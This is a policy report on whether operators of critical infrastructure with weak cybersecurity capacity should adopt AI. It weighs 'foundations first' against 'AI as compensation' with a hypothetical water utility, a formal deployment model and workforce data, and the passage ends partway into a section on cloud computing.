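# Deploying AI in Critical Infrastructure Where Cybersecurity Capacity Is Weak

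## Critical systems, weak security capacity and three uses of AI

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals, payment networks and identity registers. Their operators are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, answer customers and look for intruders. Some operators, and some of the states that depend on them, lack the security staff, monitoring, backups or laws needed to detect and recover from an attack. They have to decide whether to delay AI until these are in place or use it to supply part of what is missing.

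A hypothetical water utility serves a town of 80,000 people and employs one network engineer, who also looks after the printers. Nobody monitors the network. A program copies the utility's files to a backup drive every week, but nobody has ever tried to restore them. A vendor now offers an AI system that will forecast demand, recommend when to run the pumps and, for a higher fee, run them itself. The utility loses water through leaks and pays a lot for electricity, so the offer is a good one on its merits.

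Weak security capacity comes from weak institutions and a lack of money, and rich countries have it too. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, reports that rural water utilities in the United States usually have no security experts on staff and run old, insecure equipment on very tight budgets. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) counts dozens of US water utilities that had to take systems offline, work by hand or suspend billing after attacks in recent years. The suspects in the latest series of attacks, which Jones (2026) covers in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems*, have links to Iran.

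### Inside the utility's network

The utility's network has two parts. Information technology (IT) handles information and includes the office's email server, billing system, customer database and staff laptops. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

The pumps, valves and chlorine dosers are at the bottom of the OT half, along with the sensors that measure pressure and flow. The next layer up holds programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that follow fixed rules, such as starting a pump when a tank falls below a set level. The control room is above those, where an operator watches the plant on a screen and can override a controller. A database called the historian stores years of readings. The Purdue model, the usual scheme for such drawings, numbers the layers from 0 for the field devices to 3 for site-wide supervision,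 and puts the office at levels 4 and 5.

The gateway between the two halves is a firewall, a device that lets some traffic through and blocks the rest. It should pass little more than the daily flow totals that billing needs, but a rule the engineer added some years ago so that the pump contractor could log in from home is still in place.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards body NIST, describes how protecting equipment such as pumps differs from protecting office computers. An office can restart a misbehaving computer, whereas a plant often has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, but control equipment lasts ten to fifteen, sometimes longer, so a plant may depend on an operating system whose maker no longer fixes it. Many OT systems lack encryption, error logs or password protection, and some lack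 the memory to add them. Isolation used to make up for many of these weaknesses, because the old equipment ran its own protocols on its own wires. OT has lost much of that isolation because it now uses ordinary network technology so that managers can see operating data and contractors can connect.

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could enter or influence it. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three other federal bodies, concentrates on a few openings that take little skill to exploit. Some operators connect controllers straight to the public internet, where anyone can find them with tools that search for open ports. Some never change the manufacturer's default password, and some give contractors remote access on loose terms. An attacker can also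 begin in the office, with a deceptive email to a billing clerk, and then look for a way across the gateway.

Suppose a thief gets hold of the pump contractor's password and logs in one night. Several ordinary controls decide how bad the night becomes.

Segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot move freely to the others. In a well-segmented plant, the contractor's account can reach only one maintenance computer, whereas in the invented utility it can reach everything on the OT side. A well-segmented plant also has a buffer network between it and the office. OT systems send their figures there for the billing system to collect, so neither side has to log in to the other.

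Patching, which means installing the vendor's repair for a known flaw, would stop a thief who relies on that flaw to move between machines. It is slow in OT because the vendor and the operator must both test each repair and then wait for a planned outage. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024, *Top Cyber Actions for Securing Water Systems*) advises using scheduled downtime and starting with the flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A plant that cannot patch quickly depends more on segmentation.

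Logging records who connected, when, and what they changed, but it doesn't stop intruders. It is useful only if a person or a program reads the records. Otherwise, the thief at this utility could stay in the system for months.

Backups let the operator return to a known good state. The EPA fact sheet tells utilities to keep three copies of their data on two kinds of media, with one copy off the premises, and to disconnect backups from the network and test them. The invented utility's drive stays plugged in all week, so an intruder who encrypted the billing files for ransom could encrypt the backup as well.

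A national or sector incident response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, receives reports of intrusions and helps contain them. It may be the only source of specialists for an operator with one engineer. It can also warn other towns, provided the town that was attacked reports what happened.

The last of these is manual fallback, the tested ability to keep a service running without the automated system. CISA wants operators to practise it routinely. Staff need to know which valves to turn, and they gradually lose that knowledge when a plant has run automatically for a decade.

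### What is missing when capacity is weak

Baseline cybersecurity capacity is the staff, routines, laws and basic controls that let a state and its operators prevent, notice and recover from intrusions. Where it is weak, a utility may have no list of the devices on its network, so a fix for a known flaw can miss a machine, and its staff may not know whom to call for help. The state may have no response team, no law requiring hospitals to report breaches, and public salaries too low to keep security specialists. The *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM)* (2021), from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), divides national capacity into five dimensions because buying equipment fills only part of the gap.

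Weak security capacity is partly due to low spending. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* puts yearly cybersecurity spending at about one US dollar per person in India and Mexico, compared with 30 dollars in the United States and Canada. But national averages don't show how the money is divided among operators, and even in the United States some rural waterworks have no security expert.

Capacity also varies widely within one country. A central bank may have a security team working around the clock while a nearby public hospital shares a technician with two clinics. Official surveys find this pattern in well-resourced places too. In Finland, *Cyber survey of Finnish sectors 2025* (2025), by the national emergency supply agency, Huoltovarmuuskeskus, ranks finance and telecommunications near the top and food, ports and logistics at the bottom. The leading sectors are heavily regulated, or sell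 services that customers would not buy without good security. CyberMaterial (2026) summarises a similar finding from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that banking, electricity and telecommunications lead, while health, water and public administration are among seven sectors whose importance to society exceeds their ability to defend themselves. A country's banks could therefore be ready for AI while its hospitals are not.

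Some of this capacity can come from outside the operator. Since August 2026 the Water Watch Center, a joint effort of the US rural water association and a group of volunteer hackers, has paid security firms to monitor rural utilities' networks at no charge to the utilities. By November it was serving utilities in 26 states, Geller reports. Such help matters for AI as well as for security in general. In *SoK*, a survey of how advanced AI changes the risks to infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) treat an organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from failures as a security property in its own right. They argue that every other kind of risk gets worse where this ability is weak.

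### Three uses of AI and the access each one needs

Debates about "AI in critical infrastructure" often group together software that would be used in quite different parts of a utility's systems. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University, sorts AI uses by whether they belong to IT, to OT or to one particular sector. For someone deciding whether to accept an offer, it is probably more useful to sort them by purpose and access.

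Operational AI, such as the vendor's pump system, helps run the service itself. To forecast demand, the system only has to read the historian. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries signed, recommends that the plant push its data out to wherever the AI runs, with no permanent connection leading back in. A version that runs the pumps needs permission to send commands to the controllers. In that case, the agencies want a human involved in active control and a way to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation.

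Operational AI also brings new failure modes, or ways for a system to stop working or do harm, with or without an attacker. For example, a model trained on ten years of household demand may forecast badly after a bottling plant opens in the town. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that it may need an internet connection to work. A utility could therefore acquire operational AI without choosing to, just by replacing a worn-out controller.

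AI in administration and public services does office work, such as answering customers' questions about water bills. A billing chatbot needs to read customer records and, if it can correct bills, write to the billing system. It has no reason to access OT systems. A compromised chatbot could leak thousands of addresses or send out wrong bills, but it would not interrupt the water supply. Office AI endangers the plant mainly through informal use by staff. Thapa and colleagues use the term shadow AI for tools that an organisation has neither approved nor documented. A technician who pastes a network diagram into a public chatbot to get help with a fault gives an outside company the kind of document that CISA ranks among the most valuable to an attacker.

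Defensive AI finds flaws, watches networks, sorts alerts or repairs software. Crichton and colleagues trace the use of AI to scan security logs back to the 1990s. At the utility, it might read the login records and flag the contractor's session at three in the morning, but it would need records from both halves of the network, and this utility keeps none. To cut off the session by itself, it would also need administrator rights over accounts and the firewall, which would make it one of the most powerful users at the utility. On the OT side, NIST warns that some equipment vendors forbid outside security products and may withdraw support from a customer who installs one.

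Authority exposure is how much data an AI system can access and how much power it has to act, and therefore how much harm its compromise can do. A system's purpose does not fully determine its exposure. A security tool with administrator rights has a great deal of exposure, while a forecasting tool that only receives exported readings has little, though a bad forecast can still mislead an operator who trusts it. In any of the three uses, an AI agent, which takes actions through other software, has more exposure than a system that only gives advice.

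### Three positions and the questions that divide them

Foundations first is the position that critical systems should not use AI until basic security is in place. The main reason for it comes from *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), which warns states against letting AI strategy crowd out basic security. The paper argues that AI lets attackers exploit basic weaknesses at greater scale, so patching, careful handling of passwords and monitoring remain the main near-term protection.

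AI as compensation is the position that such operators should adopt AI quickly because it can make up for the security capacity they lack. Crichton and colleagues argue that small providers can hardly risk falling behind in AI for cyber defence, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) adds that defenders who adopt late give attackers the chance to find flaws first.

Limited adoption is the position that the pace of adoption should depend on the system, and that AI's authority should be small and reversible. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment, with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to undo the AI's actions.

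The invented utility would get different advice from each camp. A believer in foundations first would turn the vendor down for now, close the contractor's login and test the backup drive. Someone who favours AI as compensation would look for a tool to watch the network, since the utility is not going to hire a night shift. An advocate of limited adoption might take the forecasts, on exported data, and refuse the version that runs the pumps. None of them would defend the open gateway. They disagree mostly about matters of fact:

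- Can anyone measure readiness? Foundations first needs a line that an operator or a state can be seen to cross. Capacity scores already steer investment, as *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) points out, so whatever a score misses is likely to go without money too.
- What caused past breaches? If most of them began with default passwords and missing patches, the cheapest protection has little to do with AI.
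- Does delay protect anyone? A utility that refuses AI still faces attackers who use it.
- What does AI add to the risk? The answer may differ sharply between a tool that reads exported data and one that sends commands.
- What does waiting cost? For the utility, the cost is leaks and electricity bills. For a hospital without enough specialists it could be missed diagnoses, which makes delay much harder to defend.
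- Does defensive AI work without staff? Software can flag the contractor's login at three in the morning, but the utility's only engineer is asleep, and the tool may not have the authority to close the connection.

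## The case for securing the foundations first

Supporters of securing the foundations first mostly object to the order in which operators buy things, not to AI itself. They argue that an operator that installs AI before it can control its accounts, divide its network and restore its data will gain less from the AI, lose more when an attacker gets in, and have used scarce staff time on the wrong project.

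The Nigeria Computer Society's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence For National Cyber Resilience*, a slide presentation of June 2026, advises readers to "focus on the fundamentals first, then scale AI intelligently." The Society, a professional association, sees identity compromise, the theft or misuse of accounts, as the common factor in attacks on Nigeria's government, banks and telecoms. Its first two steps, neither of which needs AI, are therefore to protect accounts, especially those with special privileges, and to segment critical networks. At the hypothetical water utility, a second proof of identity would probably have kept out the thief who had the pump contractor's password, and segmentation would have contained the damage.

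The Society wants the basics to come before AI in general, but it would not make defensive AI wait for all of them. Its plan for the next twelve months includes AI-enabled monitoring centres for each sector, along with an inventory of critical digital assets, a single platform for reporting incidents and compulsory tests of offline backups. In its list of six steps, AI for detection and response comes third, ahead of backups. The Society offers no evidence that countries which put the basics before AI did better.

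The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body, takes a similar view of resilience, arguing in the June 2026 edition of its *Policy Watch* that "resilience and sovereignty must be designed together" (DCO, 2026). It wants states to designate critical facilities in law, build spare infrastructure, vary their suppliers, arrange trusted hosting abroad and prepare their operators for disruption. A government can buy some of this, such as a second cable or a contract with a foreign data centre, but it takes years to pass a law setting out what a hospital must do when its systems fail and to rehearse outages with staff. An AI system in the hospital would depend on that law and practice as much as any other system does.

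However, the organisation does not conclude that governments should wait. One can accept that resilience comes from institutions and still want AI now. In its March edition, the DCO (2026) describes governments that already use AI to detect fraud, sort benefit claims and maintain infrastructure, and asks them to develop the ability to govern it at scale.

### Corrupt procurement and unpatched software

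Money alone may not close the gap, so the order in which a donor funds basic controls and AI may matter. Peacock oversaw IT projects in four post-Soviet countries over thirteen years. In *Impact of Corruption on Cybersecurity*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Peacock (2024) traces many unpatched systems to the way officials buy software.

An auditor can count fifty trucks, but the usual checks on quantity, delivery and price don't reveal whether a copy of software is genuine. A supplier can bill a ministry for licensed software, install a pirated copy that cost almost nothing, and share the difference with the official who signed. The ministry then has a reason to avoid the software's maker, so it stops getting updates, and flaws the maker has already fixed remain in its systems. Software bought legally can also go without updates. Peacock recalls that before 2014,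 Ukrainian ministries insisted on the most expensive network products, fell behind on the annual fees and ended up running them without licences or updates.

A bigger budget may not do much to reduce the use of pirated software. Peacock cites comparative research in which systemic corruption and tolerance of open pirate markets were the strongest predictors of a country's use of pirated software, while income was not a consistent predictor. In a comparison of eleven African countries, controlling corruption did more to reduce piracy than raising incomes or procurement budgets. Pakistan's Federal Board of Revenue spent $80 million from a 2019 World Bank loan on upgrading a data centre in Karachi. A US official soon accused it of running pirated American software there, and intruders then reportedly exploited an unsupported copy of a Microsoft product. If those reports are right, the loan paid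 for new equipment but did not change how the agency acquired its software.

Peacock does not discuss AI, so extending its points about pirated software to AI is an inference. An AI product is at least as hard to inspect as a server licence, and a ministry that can't tell a genuine copy from a pirated one will struggle to tell whether a "smart" monitoring tool detects anything. But vendors now provide a lot of AI as online services that they run and update themselves, which makes it hard to sell a ministry a pirated copy. The vendor would patch the service's own code, but the service would still connect to unpatched servers, and an official could still take a commission on an overpriced subscription.

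The evidence on corruption is also too thin to support the argument. Peacock concedes that there are few studies of corrupt software procurement and many anecdotes. He defines the Global South as every country outside the top 60 of Transparency International's corruption index, so the countries he describes are relatively corrupt by definition. Many of them also lack money and staff, so it's hard to tell whether a given server went unpatched because of corruption or because of those shortages.

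Peacock's best example of a remedy is Ukraine, which in 2016 opened ProZorro, an electronic platform that lets anyone see bids and decisions on public contracts. Senior Ukrainian officials told him that pirated and unsupported software fell from more than 80% of the software on the country's networks in 2014 to about 20% in 2020. Peacock credits this change with much of Ukraine's resilience to Russian cyberattacks in 2022. ProZorro was not the only change, since Microsoft and Cisco also set up threat teams in the country, partly because Ukraine had become a customer again. But officials can still evade the platform. In late 2023 investigators found that two senior cybersecurity officials had labelled purchases as classified to keep them off it. And when Kenya gave a single ministry control of IT purchasing, the prices of key technologies doubled or tripled.

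Peacock searched 23 national cybersecurity strategies from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and found neither "corruption" nor "pirated software" in any of them. A state could therefore complete every item in its strategy, declare its foundations ready for AI, and still be running pirated software that nobody updates.

### Leap-frogging

Leap-frogging means skipping a stage that richer countries went through, and the usual example is the mobile phone. Peacock describes rural Africans who have neither landlines nor bank branches but bank and trade by phone. He cites a study finding that between 2007 and 2016 the spread of mobile phones did more for national income in sub-Saharan Africa than any other form of investment. Few people now think those countries should have finished their landline networks first. By the same reasoning, a state could perhaps skip the slow work of building security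 teams.

Mobile networks did the landline's job without using landlines, but AI in a plant works through the systems already there. It reads the plant's stored data, logs in through the plant's accounts and, if it has the authority, sends commands to old controllers. An operator that skips the groundwork leaves out something the AI needs to work.

Vanuatu let people on scattered islands pay taxes and utility bills by phone, which saved them a day or two of travel. When ransomware froze most of the government's servers in 2022, they could no longer pay, because the new service depended on conventional security in the capital.

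That doesn't show that Vanuatu should have waited. The saved journeys were a real gain, and a government can repair its servers. The objection to leap-frogging is strong against AI that relies directly on the missing groundwork, such as a monitoring tool with no logs to read, but much weaker against a forecasting tool that works from exported data.

### Why better AI can mean less of it

AI systems are improving quickly, so the benefit of adopting them keeps growing. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a badly defended operator can still rationally want less AI as the systems improve.

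A firm in the model makes two choices. It decides how widely to deploy AI, *a*, and how much to spend on security, *d*. Deployment is an index rather than a percentage, so it can exceed 1. The firm takes three other quantities as given:

- θ (theta) is the capability of the AI.
- μ (mu) is the firm's organisational readiness, for example standardised work and staff who know how to use the tools.
- λ (lambda) is the severity of the loss if an attacker gets in. It is low where segmentation and narrow account permissions contain a breach, and high where an intruder can go anywhere.

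The firm chooses *a* and *d* to maximise

profit = (θ + μ)a − a²/2 − [a/(a + d)] × λaθ − d

The first term is the gain from AI, which grows with capability and readiness. The second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which rises faster the more widely the firm deploys AI. Without cyber risk, the firm would choose a = θ + μ. The fraction a/(a + d) is the probability that an attacker gets in through the openings AI has added. Wider deployment raises it and security spending lowers it. The damage from a breach is λaθ, and the last term is the cost of security.

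Choi's central assumption is that, in a firm with weak controls, a more capable system comes with more authority exposure. An attacker who takes over such a system can do more harm, so capability appears in the damage term.

To solve the model, first hold deployment fixed and find the best security spending. An extra unit of spending costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λθa²/(a + d)². Setting the two equal gives a + d = a√(λθ), and so

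d = a(√(λθ) − 1)

This applies when λθ is at least 1. Below that, the damage is too small to justify any spending on AI security. At the best level of spending, the probability of a breach is 1/√(λθ), so the expected loss is a√(λθ). Adding the security bill gives a total security cost of 2a√(λθ) − a. Putting that back into the profit formula leaves

profit = (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))a − a²/2

which is highest when

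a = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

When θ rises slightly, the firm gains one unit of benefit per unit of θ and loses √(λ/θ) to security. The loss exceeds the gain when θ is below λ, so in that range better AI lowers the best level of deployment. Choi calls this the deployment paradox.

Take a firm with readiness μ = 5. The table gives its best level of deployment at three levels of AI capability.

| AI capability (θ) | No cyber risk | Poor containment (λ = 4) | Good containment (λ = 1) |
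|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 9 |

With poor containment, the firm cuts deployment from 3 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and deployment returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. This matches Choi's general result that deployment is lowest at θ = λ, where it equals μ + 1 − λ, here 5 + 1 − 4 = 2. When λ is 1 or lower, the paradox disappears and deployment rises with capability throughout, as the last column shows.

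The best argument in the model for securing the foundations first is probably the gap between the last two columns. Good containment adds 2 units of deployment when capability is 1, and 6 when it is 9. The firm's maximum profit is half the square of its deployment, so at the highest capability good containment raises profit ninefold, from 4.5 to 40.5. As AI becomes more capable, an operator with poor containment gives up more profit by not improving it.

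By the same arithmetic, a firm might refuse an upgrade because it can't safely contain the stronger system. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap. If containment is poor, a firm with an old system of capability 1 makes the same profit with a new one of capability 9, and less with anything in between.

These results don't yet justify having no AI, since even the poorly contained firm deploys some, but low readiness can change that. Choi considers only firms for which λ is below μ + 1, so that some deployment is always worthwhile. A state with weak institutions may well have operators outside that range. If λ stays at 4 but readiness falls from 5 to 2, the best deployment is zero at every capability from 1 to 9. Such an operator should wait until it has better controls, better organisation or much better AI.

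Harm to outsiders strengthens the case further. When a water utility fails, most of the loss falls on the town. Choi defines *e* as the outside loss divided by the firm's own loss, and asks what a regulator would choose if it could set deployment but not the firm's security spending. The regulator would choose a = θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ). If the outside loss is only half the firm's own (e = 0.5), the regulator would set deployment for the poorly contained firm with readiness 5 at 2, 0 and 0 for the three capabilities, where the firm would have chosen 3, 2 and 3. Choi also ranks industries by λ using IBM's figures on the average cost of a data breach. Healthcare has the highest λ, and the regulator would choose zero deployment there, but Choi presents this as an illustration and not as an estimate of how much AI hospitals should use.

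### What the model leaves out

The paradox depends on how closely authority follows capability. Choi tests this by replacing θ in the damage term with θ raised to a power γ (gamma). At γ = 1 the two rise together, as in the table. At γ = 0 a better system needs no more access than a worse one, and the poorly contained firm's best deployment rises steadily from 3 to 6 to 11. Partly separating the two is enough in this example. At γ = ½ the same firm's best deployment is 3, then about 4.3, then about 8.1, and an operator that loosens the link this far avoids the paradox for any capability above 1.

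There is only indirect evidence on how tight the link is in practice. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. This shows that organisations are careless with authority, but not that they hand over more of it as systems improve, and Choi acknowledges that no existing dataset records this. The link looks weak for some uses. For example, a better demand forecaster reads the same pressure and flow records as a worse one. But a utility would probably let a more capable pump-control agent run more of its pumps. The allied guidance on AI in OT calls for separating systems that read data from systems that control equipment from the start.

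A second assumption matters more to the dispute over whether AI can compensate for weak security. Choi counts only the risk that AI adds and holds the firm's existing risk fixed. A utility with an open gateway and default passwords could be breached tomorrow without owning any AI, but the formula omits that danger. In the model, no use of AI can reduce it, not even a tool that catches the thief on the contractor's account. The model therefore can't refute the claim that AI makes a badly defended operator safer, because it rules out that possibility by assumption.

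Choi acknowledges this omission in discussing the paper's limits, mentioning AI that spots anomalies or enforces access rules, which could lower λ as capability rises. The effect could be large. If defensive AI cut λ in proportion to its capability, so that λ fell from 4 to 1 and then to 4/9, the deployment figures would again be 3, 6 and 11. Supporters of securing the foundations first would need evidence from real tools that defensive AI does much less than this for operators with few staff.

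Applying Choi's model to states is a further inference, because the model describes a firm that compares its own profits with its own losses. A state has many operators, and λ may be low at the central bank and high at a district hospital, so a single national answer would be wrong for one of them. The algebra still works if profit is read as public benefit, but the people who decide may not feel either the benefit or the loss. An official who earns a commission on each purchase, as in Peacock's account, has a reason to buy more AI than is optimal under the formula, whatever the value of λ.

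"Foundations" also has a narrower meaning in the model than in the slogan. Security spending, *d*, covers monitoring, detection and incident response, but the paradox shrinks only when λ falls, through segmentation, narrow permissions and other ways of containing damage. Choi warns that rules forcing firms to spend more on security may raise *d* without lowering λ. On this reading, a ministry that wants to prepare its waterworks for AI should divide their networks and limit the permissions of accounts such as the pump contractor's before it pays for a monitoring centre. The Nigeria Computer Society's first two steps fit this approach fairly well.

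Choi prefers to permit wider use of AI on condition that the firm meets standards for segmentation, access and containment. Choi does not recommend delay as policy, and treats limits on deployment as a fallback for regulators who cannot change a firm's controls directly. Choi's approach is close to securing the foundations first, but the wait depends on particular controls at a particular operator rather than on a country's general level of development.

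Delaying AI also does not build the missing controls. Choi shows that when the cost of reorganising a firm's systems rises steeply, the firm will rationally leave part of the security gap open, even though closing it would let the firm use AI more widely. Choi calls this rational security debt and suggests subsidies or minimum standards to reduce it. A small utility with one engineer is likely to have such debt. Ukraine needed about four years of procurement reform to get cleaner software, and the war helped by making the danger hard to ignore. If a ministry forbids AI at the waterworks but does not pay anyone to segment the network and test the backup drive, the same gateway may still be open four years later.

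## The case for using AI to make up for missing capacity

The case for AI as compensation starts from that four-year wait. Its supporters doubt that the missing staff will ever arrive at a utility like this one, and they would rather have software do part of the work now than have nobody do it. The argument runs:

1. Skilled defenders are scarce, and training more of them takes years.
2. Attackers move faster than people can respond, so part of the response has to be automatic.
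3. AI can already do part of the defenders' work, at a falling price.
4. The states with the fewest defenders therefore gain the most from adopting it quickly.

The evidence on scarcity, speed and cost is fairly good. The conclusion about who gains most also depends on AI being able to do useful work where there is nobody to work with it.

### How scarce defenders are

Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, a paper for a conference in Addis Ababa, reports that in 2023 Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals, South Africa 57,269 and the United States 482,985. These figures are actually each country's "workforce gap", the number of professionals that organisations require beyond those available, from a workforce study by ISC2 (2023), a professional association that certifies security specialists. Akintaro (2023) had already made the same mistake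 in the Nigerian press, giving 8,352 as the country's total in *Nigeria, others have 4 million cybersecurity jobs gap*. Gorsky also believes that ISC2 stopped publishing figures by country after 2023, but ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) updated both the headcounts and the gaps.

| Country | Workforce 2023 | Workforce 2024 | Shortfall 2023 | Shortfall 2024 |
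|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 25,574 | 25,620 | 8,352 | 8,827 |
| South Africa | 177,802 | 196,780 | 57,269 | 63,063 |
| United States | 1,338,507 | 1,298,804 | 482,985 | 504,307 |

The correct figures for Nigeria support Gorsky's point about as well as the wrong ones did. The United States has roughly one and a half times Nigeria's population and fifty times its security workforce, and Nigeria added only 46 professionals in a year. South Africa, by contrast, added almost 19,000, and its security workforce is not far behind that of the United States relative to population.

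The shortfall in cybersecurity professionals is a poor guide to need because it largely reflects what organisations report. A ministry that has never thought about security reports no shortage, so its needs are left out of the figure. By this measure, Nigeria lacks 26% of the professionals it requires and the United States lacks 28%, which would make Nigeria slightly better staffed. ISC2 has since changed its emphasis, and its *A Focus on Skills* (2025) explains that employers now worry more about missing skills than about the number of people.

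*SA grapples with growing demand for AI and cyber security skills* (Tredger, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the CSIR, South Africa's national research council, in which 63% of cybersecurity posts were partly or fully unfilled. More than a third of applicants had less than a quarter of the required qualifications, and only 4% had three quarters or more. The right skills are even scarcer in plants. ISC2's 2024 survey found that gaps in operational technology (OT) security skills were largest at utilities and manufacturers.

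In the same survey, 39% of respondents blamed their staff shortage mainly on lack of budget, which overtook lack of talent as the most common reason. This probably strengthens the case for AI, since a cheap tool is a better response to a shortage of money than to a shortage of expertise.

Even a country with plenty of specialists can't put enough of them in every small town. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time staff, not counting cover for illness and holidays. With only one engineer, the hypothetical water utility leaves its network unwatched for at least 128 hours a week. No plausible budget would fund its own night shift, so the network will stay unwatched during those hours unless the utility accepts the software or an outside service steps in.

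Attackers' speed makes those hours more dangerous. Intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, according to figures from the security firm CrowdStrike cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Attackers in poorer countries have AI too. INTERPOL found it involved in 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026). Gorsky concludes that the threat grows within months but the capacity to respond takes years to build, so any plan that depends on training a new generation of specialists comes too late for the present danger.

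### What AI can take over

Adrian and colleagues want "machine-speed defense" to match attacks that run at machine speed. They identify five functions in which AI already helps defenders. The table shows how each would apply to the hypothetical utility and what the utility would need first.

| Function | What AI might do at the utility | What it needs there |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and monitoring | Flag the pump contractor's login at three in the morning | Login records from both halves of the network, and someone to act on the flag |
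| Identity and fraud defence | Notice a billing clerk's account issuing refunds to strangers | A separate account for each person |
| Incident response and recovery | Sort alerts, disconnect an infected laptop, decide what to restore first | Administrator rights and working backups |
| Vulnerability discovery and secure design | Search the billing program's code for flaws | Access to the code, and a programmer to repair it |
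| Risk reporting | Write a monthly summary for the board | Accurate records, and a board that reads it |

The paper warns that defensive AI may not fully offset the advantage AI gives attackers. Defensive AI needs high-quality data, integration with other systems and sound governance, and these vary widely among firms and countries. This is a serious objection to monitoring at the utility, which keeps no records for a tool to read, and to automated response, since the utility's only backup drive is always plugged in. Bought tools may also be a poor fit, as Gorsky reports that defensive products trained on other markets' data and languages perform worse in Africa, where criminals use AI to get past the identity checks on mobile money.

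Many old controllers can't run security software, but a monitoring tool can watch the traffic between them without being installed on them. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum highlights AI role in infrastructure security* summarises an article in which Ricardo Villadiego makes this case for hospitals, utilities and power grids with small teams. Villadiego runs Lumu Technologies, a security vendor, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. These organisations would still need somebody to connect the tool to the network and decide what it may block.

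The objection is weakest against using AI to find vulnerabilities, because that work doesn't have to happen at the utility. The company that makes the billing program can search its own code, and every customer that installs the fix benefits, including those with no security staff.

This use of AI also has the strongest official backing. In *A Mythos moment?*, a July 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) call swift adoption of the most advanced models "to review code bases and fix vulnerabilities" essential. The title refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic, an AI company, announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Adrian and colleagues note that it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had been present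 for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. After the announcement, monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold.

The price of using AI is low and falling. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack takes about 100 million tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. In mid-2026 that cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest. Defenders testing their own systems pay the same price per token. But they think total costs may favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must protect every system all the time. Low prices therefore strengthen the case for adopting AI but don't guarantee that adopters will be safer than before.

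The BIS recommendation also covers only finding and repairing flaws in software. It doesn't support using AI to make up for missing capacity more broadly, such as by letting it run pumps or advise doctors. Finding flaws faster means there are more repairs to install. The number of critical flaws published worldwide rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost twenty a day after April 2026, though Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the count also reflects a growing software industry and more people looking for flaws. A utility that already installs updates late has more of them waiting, and attackers can read the published flaws too.

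Some software will not be searched for flaws unless somebody pays for it. Large companies have good reasons to search the code of a popular browser, but perhaps nobody will search the payment program that a local firm wrote for three rural banks. Adrian and colleagues point out that emerging and developing economies rely more on small vendors of this kind, which take longer to fix flaws, and suggest directing scarce computing power to such software first. They add that AI may be less effective at attacking these unusual systems, which gives some protection in the meantime. Aldasoro and colleagues give an economic reason for public funding. Firms search shared code too little because whoever finds a flaw receives only part of the benefit, and coordinated scanning can correct this. Scans funded by a ministry or a donor look like one of the best uses of AI for a state with few defenders, and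 they don't require giving AI access to any running system.

None of these bodies treats AI as a reason to skip basic security. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, say that defenders must use AI as their adversaries do, but they expect success to come from getting the basics right rather than owning the most tools. *When machines attack*, a September 2026 paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, likewise finds that the foundations of cyber resilience are unchanged, though operators must now carry out the usual practices faster and more intensively. Supporters of using AI to make up for missing capacity can reply that this advice is meant for organisations able to follow it, and is of little help to a utility that has failed for ten years to get the basics right.

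### Renting security: the cloud precedent

Poor states faced a similar choice over cloud computing, in which an organisation rents computers and software from a large provider and uses them over the internet. The World Bank's *Cloud adoption* argues that the cloud is safer than local servers for most developing countries, and that they can rent security they could not build themselves. Many governments kept their servers in their own buildings because they believed that was safer.

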